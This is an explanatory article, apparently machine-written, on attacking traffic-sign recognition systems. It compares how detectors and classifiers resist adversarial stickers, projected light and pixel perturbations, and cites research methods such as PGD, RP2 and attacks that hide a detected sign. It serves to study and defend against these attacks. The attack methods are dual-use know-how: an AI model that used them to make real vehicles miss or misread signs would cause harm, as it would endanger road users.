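# Adversarial robustness of detection and classification in two-stage vision pipelines

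## How a vision system finds an object and then identifies it

Computer vision systems recognise objects through detection and classification. Detection means finding where an object is in an image, usually by placing a rectangle (a bounding box) around it. Classification means deciding what the object is, from a fixed list of classes. A driver-assistance camera, for example, must find a road sign in a street scene and then tell a stop sign from a 50 km/h limit. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples, now handle both tasks. An attacker can alter an image, or an object in front of a camera, to make the network answer wrongly. A network's adversarial robustness is its ability to keep answering correctly despite such alterations.

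A vision system that first locates an object and then identifies it gives an attacker two stages to attack, and researchers disagree about which is weaker. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each stage receives as input and how researchers score it. Most of the evidence concerns traffic signs.

### One frame, from camera to label

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a typical current design, Edge-TSR, which runs on a small computer on a car's dashboard and receives 30 video frames a second. Every third frame goes to a detector from the fast, widely used YOLO family. Mishra and colleagues trained it to find signs of any kind without identifying them.

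This kind of detector produces far more boxes than there are signs. At each of many points across the image, an earlier version, YOLOv5, computes the coordinates of a box, the probability that the box contains any object (the objectness score), and a confidence for each class (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Effective Traffic Sign Detection via Two-Stage Fusion Neural Networks*). Some later detectors have no separate objectness output and use the highest class score instead. The detector discards boxes that score below a fixed threshold.

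Several of the surviving boxes usually surround the same sign. To remove the duplicates, the software measures how far two boxes coincide, by their intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the boxes overlap ÷ area they cover together

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The method can miss some overlapping boxes. Li and colleagues show a large box that covers almost all of a small one, but their IoU is only 0.14, so the method keeps both.

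Edge-TSR then discards boxes too small to yield a legible picture and widens the rest by 20% on each side, so that a box 50 pixels wide becomes a crop 70 pixels wide. The margin of background helps when the detector has placed the box slightly off. The software resizes the crop to fixed dimensions and passes it to a classifier, here a standard network called ResNet-50. The classifier assigns a probability to each of 41 sign classes, and the most probable class becomes the label.

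Because single frames are noisy, Edge-TSR tracks each sign from frame to frame and keeps its last five labels. Once one label has appeared at least three times with high enough average confidence, the system locks it and replaces it only if there is sustained, higher-confidence evidence for another class. This last step raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33% in the densest of the four test videos.

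The classifier in such a pipeline receives only a small image with a sign roughly in the middle, not the whole street scene. The pipeline produces this image only if the detector finds something at that location.

### Why designers separate the stages

The alternative is a joint detector, a single network that outputs boxes and class labels together. Joint detectors work well when there are few classes. Road signs are harder because there are hundreds of types, and many differ by only one digit.

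In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) tried to extend a good general sign detector with a 314-way output covering 313 sign classes and "other sign". Straightforward training did not give acceptable results. They suspected that small signs lose detail inside the detector before it assigns a label, and that training batches had too little variety because most signs in them belonged to "other sign". So they returned to a detector with one class, "sign", and trained a small separate classifier on crops, with full control over which classes each batch contained. On TT100K, a Chinese dataset, their pipeline beat an earlier system by 8.3 points, although the two were about equally good at finding signs.

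Separating detection from classification also helps when data are scarce. In *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System*, Qureshi, Hassan and colleagues (2026) started with 359 images of 35 Pakistani sign classes. They added copies with artificial blur, tilt and brightness changes, then trained a classifier that scored 92.6% on its test set but only about 58% on 58 images they had collected themselves. Retraining the classifier on a larger and better balanced set raised accuracy on real local signs to 93.1%, without any need to retrain the detector. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) makes the same case for identifying vehicle types, where an off-the-shelf detector can be used unchanged and the heavier classifier runs only on the regions that need it.

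Separating detection from classification has drawbacks. In Edge-TSR, each extra sign in view adds about 20 milliseconds of processing. Its detector also places boxes a little less precisely than the best joint detector in the comparison, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to training it without class labels. Separation alone does not guarantee better accuracy either. Without the voting step, the pipeline was 64.75% accurate, compared with 72.90% for that joint detector.

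Li and colleagues criticize pipelines in which the detector first assigns a sign to a family such as "speed limit" and the classifier chooses only within that family. If the detector mistakes a speed limit sign for a height limit sign, the classifier cannot correct the error. They instead have both networks predict the exact class and average the two predictions, with a weight of 0.4 on the detector's. Together with a better filter for oversized boxes, this raised the detection score on TT100K from 69.7 for the detector alone to 89.7. Qureshi and colleagues' detector also sorts signs into four families, but they avoid the problem by letting the classifier choose a class from any family. No version of the pipeline can recover a sign that the detector missed.

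### Two meanings of "two-stage"

The literature uses "two-stage" for two different designs, and anyone comparing attack results has to know which one an author means.

The older usage of "two-stage" describes how a detector works internally. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then labels each region and adjusts its box. YOLO locates and labels objects in one pass. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, therefore call YOLO a one-stage detector and Faster R-CNN a two-stage one, as do Mishra and colleagues.

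In the other usage, "two-stage" describes the whole system. Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*, reserve the term for systems that detect a sign, crop it and pass the crop to a classifier. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, do the same, and they list Faster R-CNN among the single-stage architectures they test. This fits their definition because Faster R-CNN has no separate classifier. Its labelling step uses features that the same network has already computed for the whole image, and one training process covers both steps. Qureshi and colleagues switch from one meaning to the other between neighbouring paragraphs.

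Naming the designs by their parts is less ambiguous. A two-stage pipeline has a detector and a separate classifier that receives a crop. A joint detector outputs boxes and labels from one model. Faster R-CNN is a proposal-based joint detector, but it can also serve as the first half of a two-stage pipeline if its only class is "sign". Ertler and colleagues used it this way.

A joint detector can still get either the location or the class wrong. According to *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026), it can put the box in the right place but assign the wrong class.

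### Scores and datasets

Accuracy, the share of crops labeled correctly, is enough to score a classifier, but detectors need a more elaborate measure. Ertler and colleagues count a detection as correct if its IoU with a hand-drawn box exceeds 0.5, and they allow each real sign only one match. They then rank all detections by confidence and move down the list, computing precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real signs found so far) at each point. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision, and its mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. A stricter version, often written mAP50-95, averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher.

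In a system with many classes, mAP measures detection and classification together. It falls when the detector misses a sign, when the box is badly placed or when the label is wrong, and mAP alone is not enough to tell which of these happened. Dividing mAP by the detector's average precision does not give the classifier's accuracy either. Ertler and colleagues report an average precision of 88.4 for finding signs and an mAP of 83.4 after classification, but the first figure pools all signs, while the second gives rare classes the same weight as common ones and leaves out "other sign".

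Four datasets recur in attack studies.

| Dataset | What an image shows | Size | Sign classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (Germany) | One cropped sign | Over 50,000 images | 43 |
| LISA (United States) | A road frame, from which researchers crop the signs | 7,855 signs in 6,610 frames | 47 |
| GTSDB (Germany) | A whole road scene with zero to six signs | 900 images | 43 |
| Mapillary (worldwide) | A whole street scene | 100,000 images, about 52,000 of them fully labelled | 313 |

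The benchmark's page, *GTSRB dataset*, lists image sizes from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels, with a border of about 10% around each sign. The training images come in runs of 30 that show the same physical sign, so about 39,000 images show only about 1,300 signs. *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* describes the companion set, GTSDB, which contains whole scenes with signs 16 to 128 pixels across. The *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* page describes a set of annotated road frames that comes with software for extracting the signs, and researchers attack classifiers on the extracted signs. Larger collections now exist, including the more than one million sign images in 454 classes that Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*.

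The choice of dataset limits which failures an experiment can measure. GTSRB images are already cropped accurately around the sign, so an experiment on them can measure how easily a classifier makes mistakes, but it includes no detector that could miss the sign or make the attack fail by placing the box differently.

### Attacks and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gives a wrong output. If x is the original image and δ the alteration, or perturbation, the model receives x + δ. Researchers usually limit δ by a perturbation budget ε. Commonly, no pixel may change by more than ε, which keeps the alteration hard for a person to notice. A patch may instead change pixels by any amount, but only within a small area. On a real road, the patch might be a sticker. Cao and colleagues also describe patches of projected light, which the attacker can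 switch off afterwards.

A classifier's margin measures how close it is to an error. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a crop of a stop sign receives 0.70 for "stop", 0.20 for "yield" and less for everything else, the margin is 0.50. When the margin is negative, the classifier assigns the wrong label.

Attackers of a sign-recognition system can have three goals:

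- A hiding attack makes the system miss an object that is there.
- An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there.
- A misreading attack leaves the object found but wrongly classified. If the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, for instance a speed limit in place of a stop sign, the attack is targeted; if any wrong class will do, it is untargeted.

Zimmer and colleagues express hiding and misreading as quantities that the attacker tries to push below zero. The quantity is the margin for untargeted misreading and, for hiding in a joint detector, the highest score of any class minus the detection threshold. An attack can cause a misreading without hiding the object. For example, if the threshold is 0.25 and an attack on a stop sign leaves "stop" at 0.44 and "yield" at 0.46, the misreading has succeeded, but a hiding attack would still have to lower both scores by about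 0.2. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal, therefore measures different things in different studies.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, they can at most submit images and observe the output. A transfer attack needs even less access, because the attacker develops the perturbation on their own model and hopes it also works on the target. Wang and colleagues regard this as the most realistic setting for commercial cars, whose makers keep the software closed. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a taxonomy of attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US standards institute NIST.

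With white-box access the usual tool is the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel so that the model's error grows fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps in that direction:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) )

Here L is the model's loss, which measures how wrong its output is for the true label y. The step size is α, and Π moves the result back within the budget ε whenever a step exceeds it. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the same formula but takes a single step of size ε from the original image. *Soft Adversarial Training Can Retain Natural Accuracy* (2022) attributes PGD's greater strength to its repeated steps.

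The same calculation supplies the best-known defence. In adversarial training, engineers attack the model while they train it and have it learn the correct labels for the attacked images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) states the aim as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation within the budget, usually by PGD, and the outer problem is to adjust the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss it causes. Each adjustment of θ also changes which perturbation is worst, so training on the current worst case might not improve the worst case overall. The paper justifies the method with Danskin's theorem, which shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case perturbation gives the right direction for updating θ. In practice, PGD finds only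 an approximate worst case, and the training covers only the kind of perturbation it includes, so a model hardened against faint changes across the whole image may still fail against a sticker.

Perturbations that work on a stored image often fail in front of a camera, because the angle, distance and light keep changing. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation to deal with this. Rather than optimise the perturbation for one picture, the attacker optimises its average effect over a whole distribution of transformations t:

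maximise over δ the average over t of log P(target class | t(x + δ))

At each step the computer draws new transformations at random, such as rotations or changes of brightness, and follows the gradient through them. Proposal-based detectors add more variation because they process the same object through many candidate regions. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that researchers have fooled Faster R-CNN by averaging over those regions as well.

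### How the errors combine

For a real sign in a single frame, a two-stage pipeline gives the right answer only if both stages succeed:

P(correct) = P(found) × P(identified correctly, given found)

If the detector finds 98% of signs and the classifier correctly names 60% of those, the system correctly identifies about 59% of all signs (0.98 × 0.60). A hiding attack lowers the detection rate, and a misreading attack lowers the classification rate. If the two rates were swapped, the system would be right equally often, but most of the car's errors would be missed signs instead of wrong labels. The formula doesn't cover appearing attacks, because they involve no real sign to find.

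Ordinary bad conditions affect detection and classification unequally. Mishra and colleagues found that the detection score fell from 73 on busy city streets to 57 on unlit rural roads, while label precision fell only from 75% to 68%. With signs of unfamiliar design or type, detection fell to 59 and label precision fell much further, to 24%. These tests show that one stage can work fairly well while the other fails, but they do not settle which stage is easier to fool on purpose, because nobody was attacking the system.

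The second factor is measured only on objects the detector finds, so it can be misleading on its own. For example, a classifier might be right on 95% of 80 nearby signs and half of 20 distant ones. If the detector finds all 100, the system names 86 correctly. If an attack hides the 20 distant signs, the classifier's accuracy on the signs it receives rises from 86% to 95%, but the system names only 76 of the 100 correctly, so a study that reported only the classifier's accuracy would record an improvement.

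One perturbation can also lower both factors, since a sticker that disrupts the classifier may shift the detector's box or reduce its score. The formula covers a single frame, but a car records a sign in many frames as it passes and may combine them. Edge-TSR does this by voting, and some production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it.

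## The case that identification is the weaker stage

People who expect the classifier to fail first argue that its task is harder, because it has to tell a 50 km/h limit from an 80, while a detector that looks for signs of any kind only has to tell them from trees, walls and sky. They also argue that the classifier is easier to attack because it works on a small, closely cropped picture, and that a box can be somewhat misplaced and still count as correct, while a label is either right or wrong. Parts of this case go back to a 2017 dispute about stickers on stop signs.

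### Signs that differ only in a numeral

European speed-limit signs share a round outline, a red border and dark digits on a pale field. Only the digits differ, and they take up a small part of the sign. A sign differs from its background in shape, colour and edges, so an attacker has more evidence to overcome when hiding a sign than when changing which speed limit it appears to show. *RED* (2024), which proposes redesigned road signs, reports that on both LISA and GTSRB a classifier typically needs a fairly large visible area to identify a sign. On today's signs, a patch of red border would fit any speed limit. The redesigned signs have patterned backgrounds that put class information into every small patch.

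The margin turns this intuition into a calculation. The scores here are the raw ones that a network produces before it converts them to probabilities, so a margin can be larger than 1. Let m be the margin over one rival class, and let w be the gradient of the score difference, which gives the effect of each pixel value on the margin. A small perturbation δ changes the margin by about w·δ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε (an L∞ limit), the attacker does best by changing every value by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The total reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute values in w, which is the L1 norm of w. The label flips once the margin reaches zero, so:

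smallest ε ≈ m ÷ ‖w‖₁

*DeepFool* (2015) finds very small perturbations that change a classifier's label. At each step, it uses a linear approximation of the classifier to find the nearest rival class and moves the image towards it. The approximation is accurate only close to the current image, so the method repeats this step until the label changes.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the L1 norm is 100. If the margin of "50" over "80" is 2, the attacker must change each pixel value by 0.02, or about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. If the margin of "sign" over "background" is 8, the change must be 0.08, or about 20 steps. The norm and margins are invented for illustration.

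These figures also depend on the gradient being the same size in both cases. If the score for "sign" against "background" changed four times as much with each pixel, the norm would be 400, the required change would be 8 ÷ 400 = 0.02, and the detector would lose its advantage. Two things that look very different to a person may be close together for a network, so the argument needs to be supported by measurements.

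### Do coarse labels hold up better?

If similar labels are the problem, a network should resist attack better when it only has to get the broad category right. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The classes are sorted into 20 groups, so pine and oak both count as trees.

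Ma and colleagues attacked their networks with PGD, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. They measured how often the network chose the correct class (fine accuracy) and how often it chose a class in the correct group (coarse accuracy). On 1,000 of the test images, they also ran a more thorough attack that tried every class outside the correct group as a target.

| Training | Fine accuracy, untargeted attack | Coarse accuracy, untargeted attack | Coarse accuracy, attack aimed at other groups |
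|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 21% | 38% | 25% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 27% | 41% | 30% |

Under the untargeted attack, the ordinary network's predictions were never the right class, but they were in the right group a quarter of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. So when any error will do, the attack often ends at a similar class, as expected from the numeral argument. That protection disappeared when the attacker aimed at other groups. A change of 8/255 is about 0.03, so for this network even the boundaries between trees and trucks were within 0.03 of nearly every image. Ma and colleagues also trained a separate network on the 20 coarse labels alone. Without adversarial training, its accuracy fell to 0% when they attacked it directly.

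For the adversarially trained networks, the advantage of coarse labels shrank from about 15 points to about 3. The real advantage is probably somewhat larger, because the attack on the fine labels was less thorough. It cannot be negative, because any answer in the wrong group is also the wrong class.

Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, worked with road signs directly. They sorted the German signs by shape and let a classifier choose only among signs of the same shape. Their measure was the certified radius, the size of perturbation below which a mathematical guarantee rules out any change of label. To compute it, they add random noise to an image many times and record how often each label comes up:

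R ≥ (σ ÷ 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent label, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A wider gap between the two labels gives a larger radius. If the other scores stay the same, deleting labels from the list can remove the runner-up but cannot create a closer one, so the gap stays the same or widens.

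The gain on road signs was small. For round signs, the average radius rose from 1.083 to 1.090 at the lowest noise level and from 2.327 to 2.400 at the highest. For triangular signs, it rose by 2% or less. This fits the numeral argument, because the signs most easily confused with a speed-limit sign are probably other round signs, which stay on the list. In a small follow-up, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the car's location to narrow the list to speed limits alone, and the radius grew further. That suggests a speed-limit sign can be confused with other round signs as well as with other numerals. Their shape classifier used lidar, a laser scanner that stickers do not affect, so the experiment did not test how well a camera-based detector would resist an attack.

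Their best result for coarse labels comes from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. After adversarial training, a network that only had to tell living from non-living things was 84% accurate under attack, compared with 39% for their ten-class network and 45% for a published benchmark. Part of that gap exists because six of the ten classes are animals, so answering "living" every time would score 60%.

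Attacks on particular pairs of signs give a more direct test. Zimmer and colleagues simulated infrared projections onto German signs and chose the wrong label in advance. In dim light, the attack made the classifier label other speed-limit signs as the lowest limit in 96.1% of cases and as the highest in 99.9%. Turning a stop sign into a speed limit succeeded in only 76.4% of cases and took more attempts, which they attribute to how different the signs look. On the American signs in LISA, however, even the stop-sign attack succeeded in 98.5% of cases. Success also varied among speed limits. In brighter light, it was 99% for turning a 30 into a 20 but 81% for turning a 60 into a 20. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that the choice of signs has only a minor effect. Attacks need fewer attempts when the signs look similar, but a classifier without defences can also confuse signs that look nothing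 alike.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known attack on a sign classifier used such a dissimilar pair. In 2017 it was still unclear whether an altered object would keep fooling a classifier as a camera moved past it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tried to make a classifier label a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

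Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), resembles expectation over transformation. It minimises the sum of three terms:

size of the pattern + printing error + average loss for the chosen wrong label over many views

The views include real photographs taken from different distances and angles, and images with synthetic changes in crop, brightness and perspective. Eykholt and colleagues thought synthetic changes alone were too crude to capture all the variation outdoors. The printing term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. A mask confines the pattern to the sign, because an attacker cannot control the background, and can also make the pattern look like ordinary graffiti in shape.

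The main target was LISA-CNN, a small network that was 91% accurate on 17 types of American sign. In the laboratory, the team photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Black and white stickers that looked like abstract art made the classifier label the sign "speed limit 45" in every picture, and stickers that looked like graffiti did so in two thirds of them. The team then filmed the sign with the abstract stickers from a car moving at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. Against a second network, which the team trained mostly on German signs, similar stickers worked in 80% of the laboratory pictures and 87.5% of the drive-by frames. A picture counted as a success only if the classifier had correctly identified the clean sign from the same position.

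In another test, Eykholt and colleagues altered only the arrow on a right-turn warning sign, aiming to have it classified as a stop sign. The classifier labelled it "stop" from 11 of the 15 positions and "added lane", another warning sign, from three others. They suggest that warning signs look so alike that small changes can cause the classifier to confuse them. That may explain the three "added lane" results, but the label was usually "stop", and stop signs have a different shape and colour.

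Sign classifiers remain vulnerable. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a display to draw pictures in near-infrared light, which cameras register but people cannot see. The paper reports high success rates on two signs against 12 models from several families, at distances of up to 20 metres.

### Would the stickers fool a detector?

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) was a quick reply to RP2. It ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos that the RP2 team had published. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the pictures, and in the videos they detected the altered signs "about as well" as real ones. Both had more trouble with small, distant signs, and YOLO lost them sooner. Lu and colleagues saw no point in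 testing statistical significance because they thought the results were so clear.

Their explanation began with the fact that Eykholt and colleagues had cropped the sign out of each frame by hand before passing it to the classifier. After a close crop and a resize, a sign 40 feet away fills the picture just as one 5 feet away does, but less sharply. Resizing can also stretch a sign seen from the side back towards its normal width. Cropping and resizing had therefore removed most of the variation that might have disrupted the stickers' effect on the classifier. A detector must find its own box and rarely places it exactly, so the pattern has to work wherever the sign sits within the box.

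Eykholt and colleagues later tested this themselves, using random crops that were sure to contain most of the sign. LISA-CNN labelled an average of 70% of the images "speed limit 45", down from 100%, and mislabelled 90% overall. For the second classifier, the attack produced its chosen label in 60% of cases, down from 80%, and every label was wrong. Loose cropping therefore made it harder for the attacker to choose the wrong label, but it rarely restored the right one. This matters for real pipelines such as Edge-TSR, which crop less tightly than a person would.

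Lu and colleagues also pointed to the sign classifiers' low resolution. The classifiers worked on images of 32×32 pixels. YOLO at the time divided a 448×448 image into a 7×7 grid, so each cell covered 64×64 pixels, four times as many as a classifier's whole image. In a close crop, almost every pixel is evidence for a stop sign, so an attacker has less evidence to change when there are fewer pixels.

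The argument from image size is the weakest part of the case. A sticker that covers a fifth of a sign covers a fifth of its pixels at any resolution. A distant sign may also fill only a small part of a YOLO cell, with the rest showing background. For faint changes across the whole image, extra pixels can help the attacker. The L1 norm in the margin formula sums over all pixel values, so it may grow with the image, which would reduce the change needed per pixel. Larger images have not stopped physical attacks. Zimmer and colleagues optimised their real-world projections on 224×224-pixel images, and every projection against the classifier worked at their standard indoor camera position.

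The last reason was context. When YOLO labels a box, it also uses features from outside it. A car's camera might pick up the pole, the kerb and the junction around a stop sign, and an attacker who can only put stickers on the sign cannot change those. A separate classifier receives almost none of this context. Lu and colleagues did not claim to know how much the extra information helps.

Lu and colleagues' experiment was a weaker test of detectors than it first appears. Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for LISA-CNN, a very different model from YOLO, so the experiment tested only whether the attack would transfer. The attack failed to transfer, but stickers designed for a detector might still have worked. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that detectors might be vulnerable and claimed only that nobody had yet shown it. The final version of Eykholt and colleagues' paper reported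 that an improved RP2 had fooled YOLO.

Lu and colleagues also did not report detection rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the stickers had no effect on detection or made the detectors miss the sign in, say, a tenth of the frames.

A bigger difficulty for the argument about stages is that YOLO and Faster R-CNN locate and label objects jointly. When either one drew a box marked "stop sign", both the location and the label had survived the attack. The experiment therefore compared a small classifier of close crops with two larger joint detectors, and it did not isolate localisation. The available labels also differed. The YOLO model was trained on COCO, a general photograph collection whose 80 categories include the stop sign but no other road sign, so it could not have output "speed limit 45". The result is still compatible with the numeral argument, since a model with no labels for similar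 signs kept the right label, but the two systems differed in too many other ways to conclude that the lack of similar labels was the reason.

### A misplaced box can still be correct

The usual scoring rule gives boxes some room for error. Take a square sign with sides of length s and a box of the same size that has slipped sideways by a distance d:

IoU = (s − d) ÷ (s + d)

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box of the right size can be shifted sideways by up to a third of its width and still count as a detection. For a sign 90 pixels wide, that is almost 30 pixels. A box centred on the sign can be up to 1.4 times as wide and as tall as the sign. Labels have no such tolerance. The label on a "50" sign becomes wrong as soon as "80" scores higher than "50", however small the difference. An attack that disturbs the box and the label to a similar degree might therefore count only as a classification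 error.

Some of this advantage comes from the choice of threshold. Lu and colleagues note that even very good detectors score much worse as the required IoU rises, so boxes look stable partly because researchers require only a low IoU. The tolerance also applies only to the box's location. The detector reports a box only if its score passes a cut-off, so an attack that pushes the score just below the cut-off removes the box as abruptly as an attack on the classifier changes a label.

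In a two-stage pipeline, a box that passes the IoU test can still cause the classifier to fail. If the box is shifted sideways by a third of the sign's width, the crop misses a third of the sign. Widening the box by 20% on each side, as Edge-TSR does, still leaves out about 13% of the sign, which could include part of a digit on a speed-limit sign. If the classifier then misreads the sign, a simple count of errors would record a correct detection and a classification failure, even though the detector caused the error.

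### An attack on a complete pipeline

In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) tested a detector followed by a separate classifier, which neither side in the stop-sign dispute did. Their detector was the circle Hough transform, a classical algorithm that extracts the edges in a frame and looks for sets of edges that form a circle. The system cropped each circle, resized it to 32×32 pixels and passed it to a neural network that was 98.5% accurate on GTSRB. If the network's confidence was too low, the system discarded the detection.

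Sitawarin and colleagues optimised their patterns against the classifier under random changes in brightness, size and perspective. They tested three kinds of sign: speed-limit signs with faint alterations, altered company logos, and plain discs with a coloured shape or text. Each was meant to make the system report a particular traffic sign. They printed the signs 30 inches across, mounted them by a road and drove towards them from 25 metres away at about 16 km/h, running the pipeline on every fifth frame.

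| Printed sign | Share of detected frames with the attacker's chosen label |
|---|---|
| Altered speed-limit sign | 92.8% |
| Altered logo | 52.5% |
| Plain disc with a pattern | 96.5% |

The altered speed-limit signs were designed to be classified as a different speed limit, which Sitawarin and colleagues suggest may have contributed to the high rate. Selection probably contributed too, because they printed only two signs of each kind, chosen for doing well in simulation. Of all 440 altered traffic signs they generated, only 54% fooled the classifier even as digital images.

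The speed-limit result is a clear example of a misreading attack. A faint pattern inside a sign leaves its round outline intact, and this detector needs only the outline. But the attackers did not try to disrupt the outline, so the test does not show which stage is easier to fool.

The logos and discs produced appearing attacks, since no real traffic sign was there. They succeeded because the detector accepts any circle, so only the classifier can reject objects that are not signs. The classifier's predictions for unaltered logos changed with the viewing angle and usually had low confidence, so the system could filter them out, but its predictions for altered logos were stable and confident. In a pipeline like this, a weak classifier can cause the system to report signs that don't exist as well as misread real ones.

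Sitawarin and colleagues report success rates only for frames in which the detector found the sign. They do not report how often the detector missed it, so the attack may have succeeded in a much smaller share of all frames.

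## The case that detection is no safer

RP2's stickers failed against two detectors in 2017, but their creators did not consider detectors safer than classifiers. "Detectors are not any more safe," Evtimov and colleagues wrote in a poster, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*. The main argument for this view is that a detector also classifies. For each region of an image, it chooses between "object" and "background", and it reports an object only if a score passes a threshold. An attacker who lowers that score below the threshold can make the detector miss a sign without moving any box.

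### Hiding a sign by lowering its score

YOLO v2, an early version of YOLO, divides an image into a 19×19 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, or 1,805 in total. Each box has an objectness score, here called box confidence, and a probability for each class. As Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, explain, the detector keeps a box only if:

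box confidence × highest class probability ≥ threshold

The default threshold is 0.25. In an invented example, a nearby stop sign has a box confidence and a class probability of 0.95 each, which multiply to a score of about 0.90. A distant sign has 0.6 for each, which gives a score of 0.36. The attacker must lower the nearby sign's score by 0.65 but the distant sign's by only 0.11, and can do so by lowering either factor. If the distant sign's box confidence drops from 0.6 to 0.4, its score falls to 0.24 and the box disappears.

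The margin formula from the case against classifiers carries over, with the distance to the threshold in place of the gap between two classes:

smallest ε ≈ (score − threshold) ÷ ‖w‖₁

Here w is the gradient of the box's score. The formula covers one box, but several boxes usually surround a sign, and the attack fails if any of their scores stays above the threshold. Eykholt and colleagues therefore minimise the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the image, because once that score is below the threshold, all the others are too.

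Small signs tend to be harder for detectors. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained four common detectors on Chinese road signs and found that mAP was 19 to 36 points lower for small signs than for large ones. With a fifth detector, YOLOv5, confidence in an unaltered sign dropped sharply beyond 25 metres. Distance can also make an attack harder. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that from far away the camera recorded a sign's shape, general colour and lettering but not the details of their adversarial pattern.

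Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, tested hiding on stored images. The loss used to train YOLOv3 has separate terms for whether an object exists, where its box is and what class it belongs to. If the attacker wants the detector to output nothing, there are no correct boxes or classes to compare with, and only the existence term remains. Up to a constant, it is:

loss = −Σ log(1 − Cᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the objectness of box i, and the loss shrinks as every Cᵢ approaches zero. This attack reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 83.4 to 0.3 while changing each pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks that changed the labels instead reduced it to between 1.7 and 4.6. On SSD300, another joint detector, changing the labels did more damage than hiding objects, reducing mAP to between 0.8 and 2.8, compared with 5.6 for hiding. Neither kind of attack was consistently stronger, and both nearly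 disabled the detectors.

### What Lu and colleagues conceded

These were faint changes to stored images, whereas the dispute over the stop sign was about real objects. In December 2017, two months after the reply by Lu and colleagues, members of the same team fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed stop signs from an approaching camera and digitally placed the same pattern on the sign in every frame. They then took Faster R-CNN's highest stop-sign score in each frame and adjusted the pattern to lower the average of these scores.

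In a single image, a tiny change made the detector miss the stop sign or label it a vase. A pattern that worked across many views had to alter the sign drastically. When two such patterns were applied digitally, the detector found the sign in only 1 of 110 frames with one and 10 of 110 with the other. The patterns had little effect once they were printed and stuck to a real sign. Faster R-CNN found the printed signs in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for ordinary stop signs nearby.

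Only a third, much more extreme pattern worked outdoors. The table adds up the counts over two backgrounds and two levels of print brightness.

| Distance | Frames in which Faster R-CNN found the altered sign | Frames in which it found an ordinary sign |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 14 of 89 (16%) | 48 of 85 (56%) |
| Medium | 8 of 51 (16%) | 40 of 51 (78%) |
| Near | 56 of 69 (81%) | 63 of 69 (91%) |

The ordinary signs were 20 inches across and the altered ones 30, so the comparison probably understates the attack's effect at long range. The results still fit the threshold argument, because the pattern usually hid distant signs and rarely hid near ones. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign worked only occasionally and only from far away.

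In the paper, Lu and colleagues concede that detectors can be fooled, including by printed objects. They keep a narrower version of their first position, that fooling a detector on the road takes large and obvious changes. They take this as a sign that predicting boxes is "a form of natural defense".

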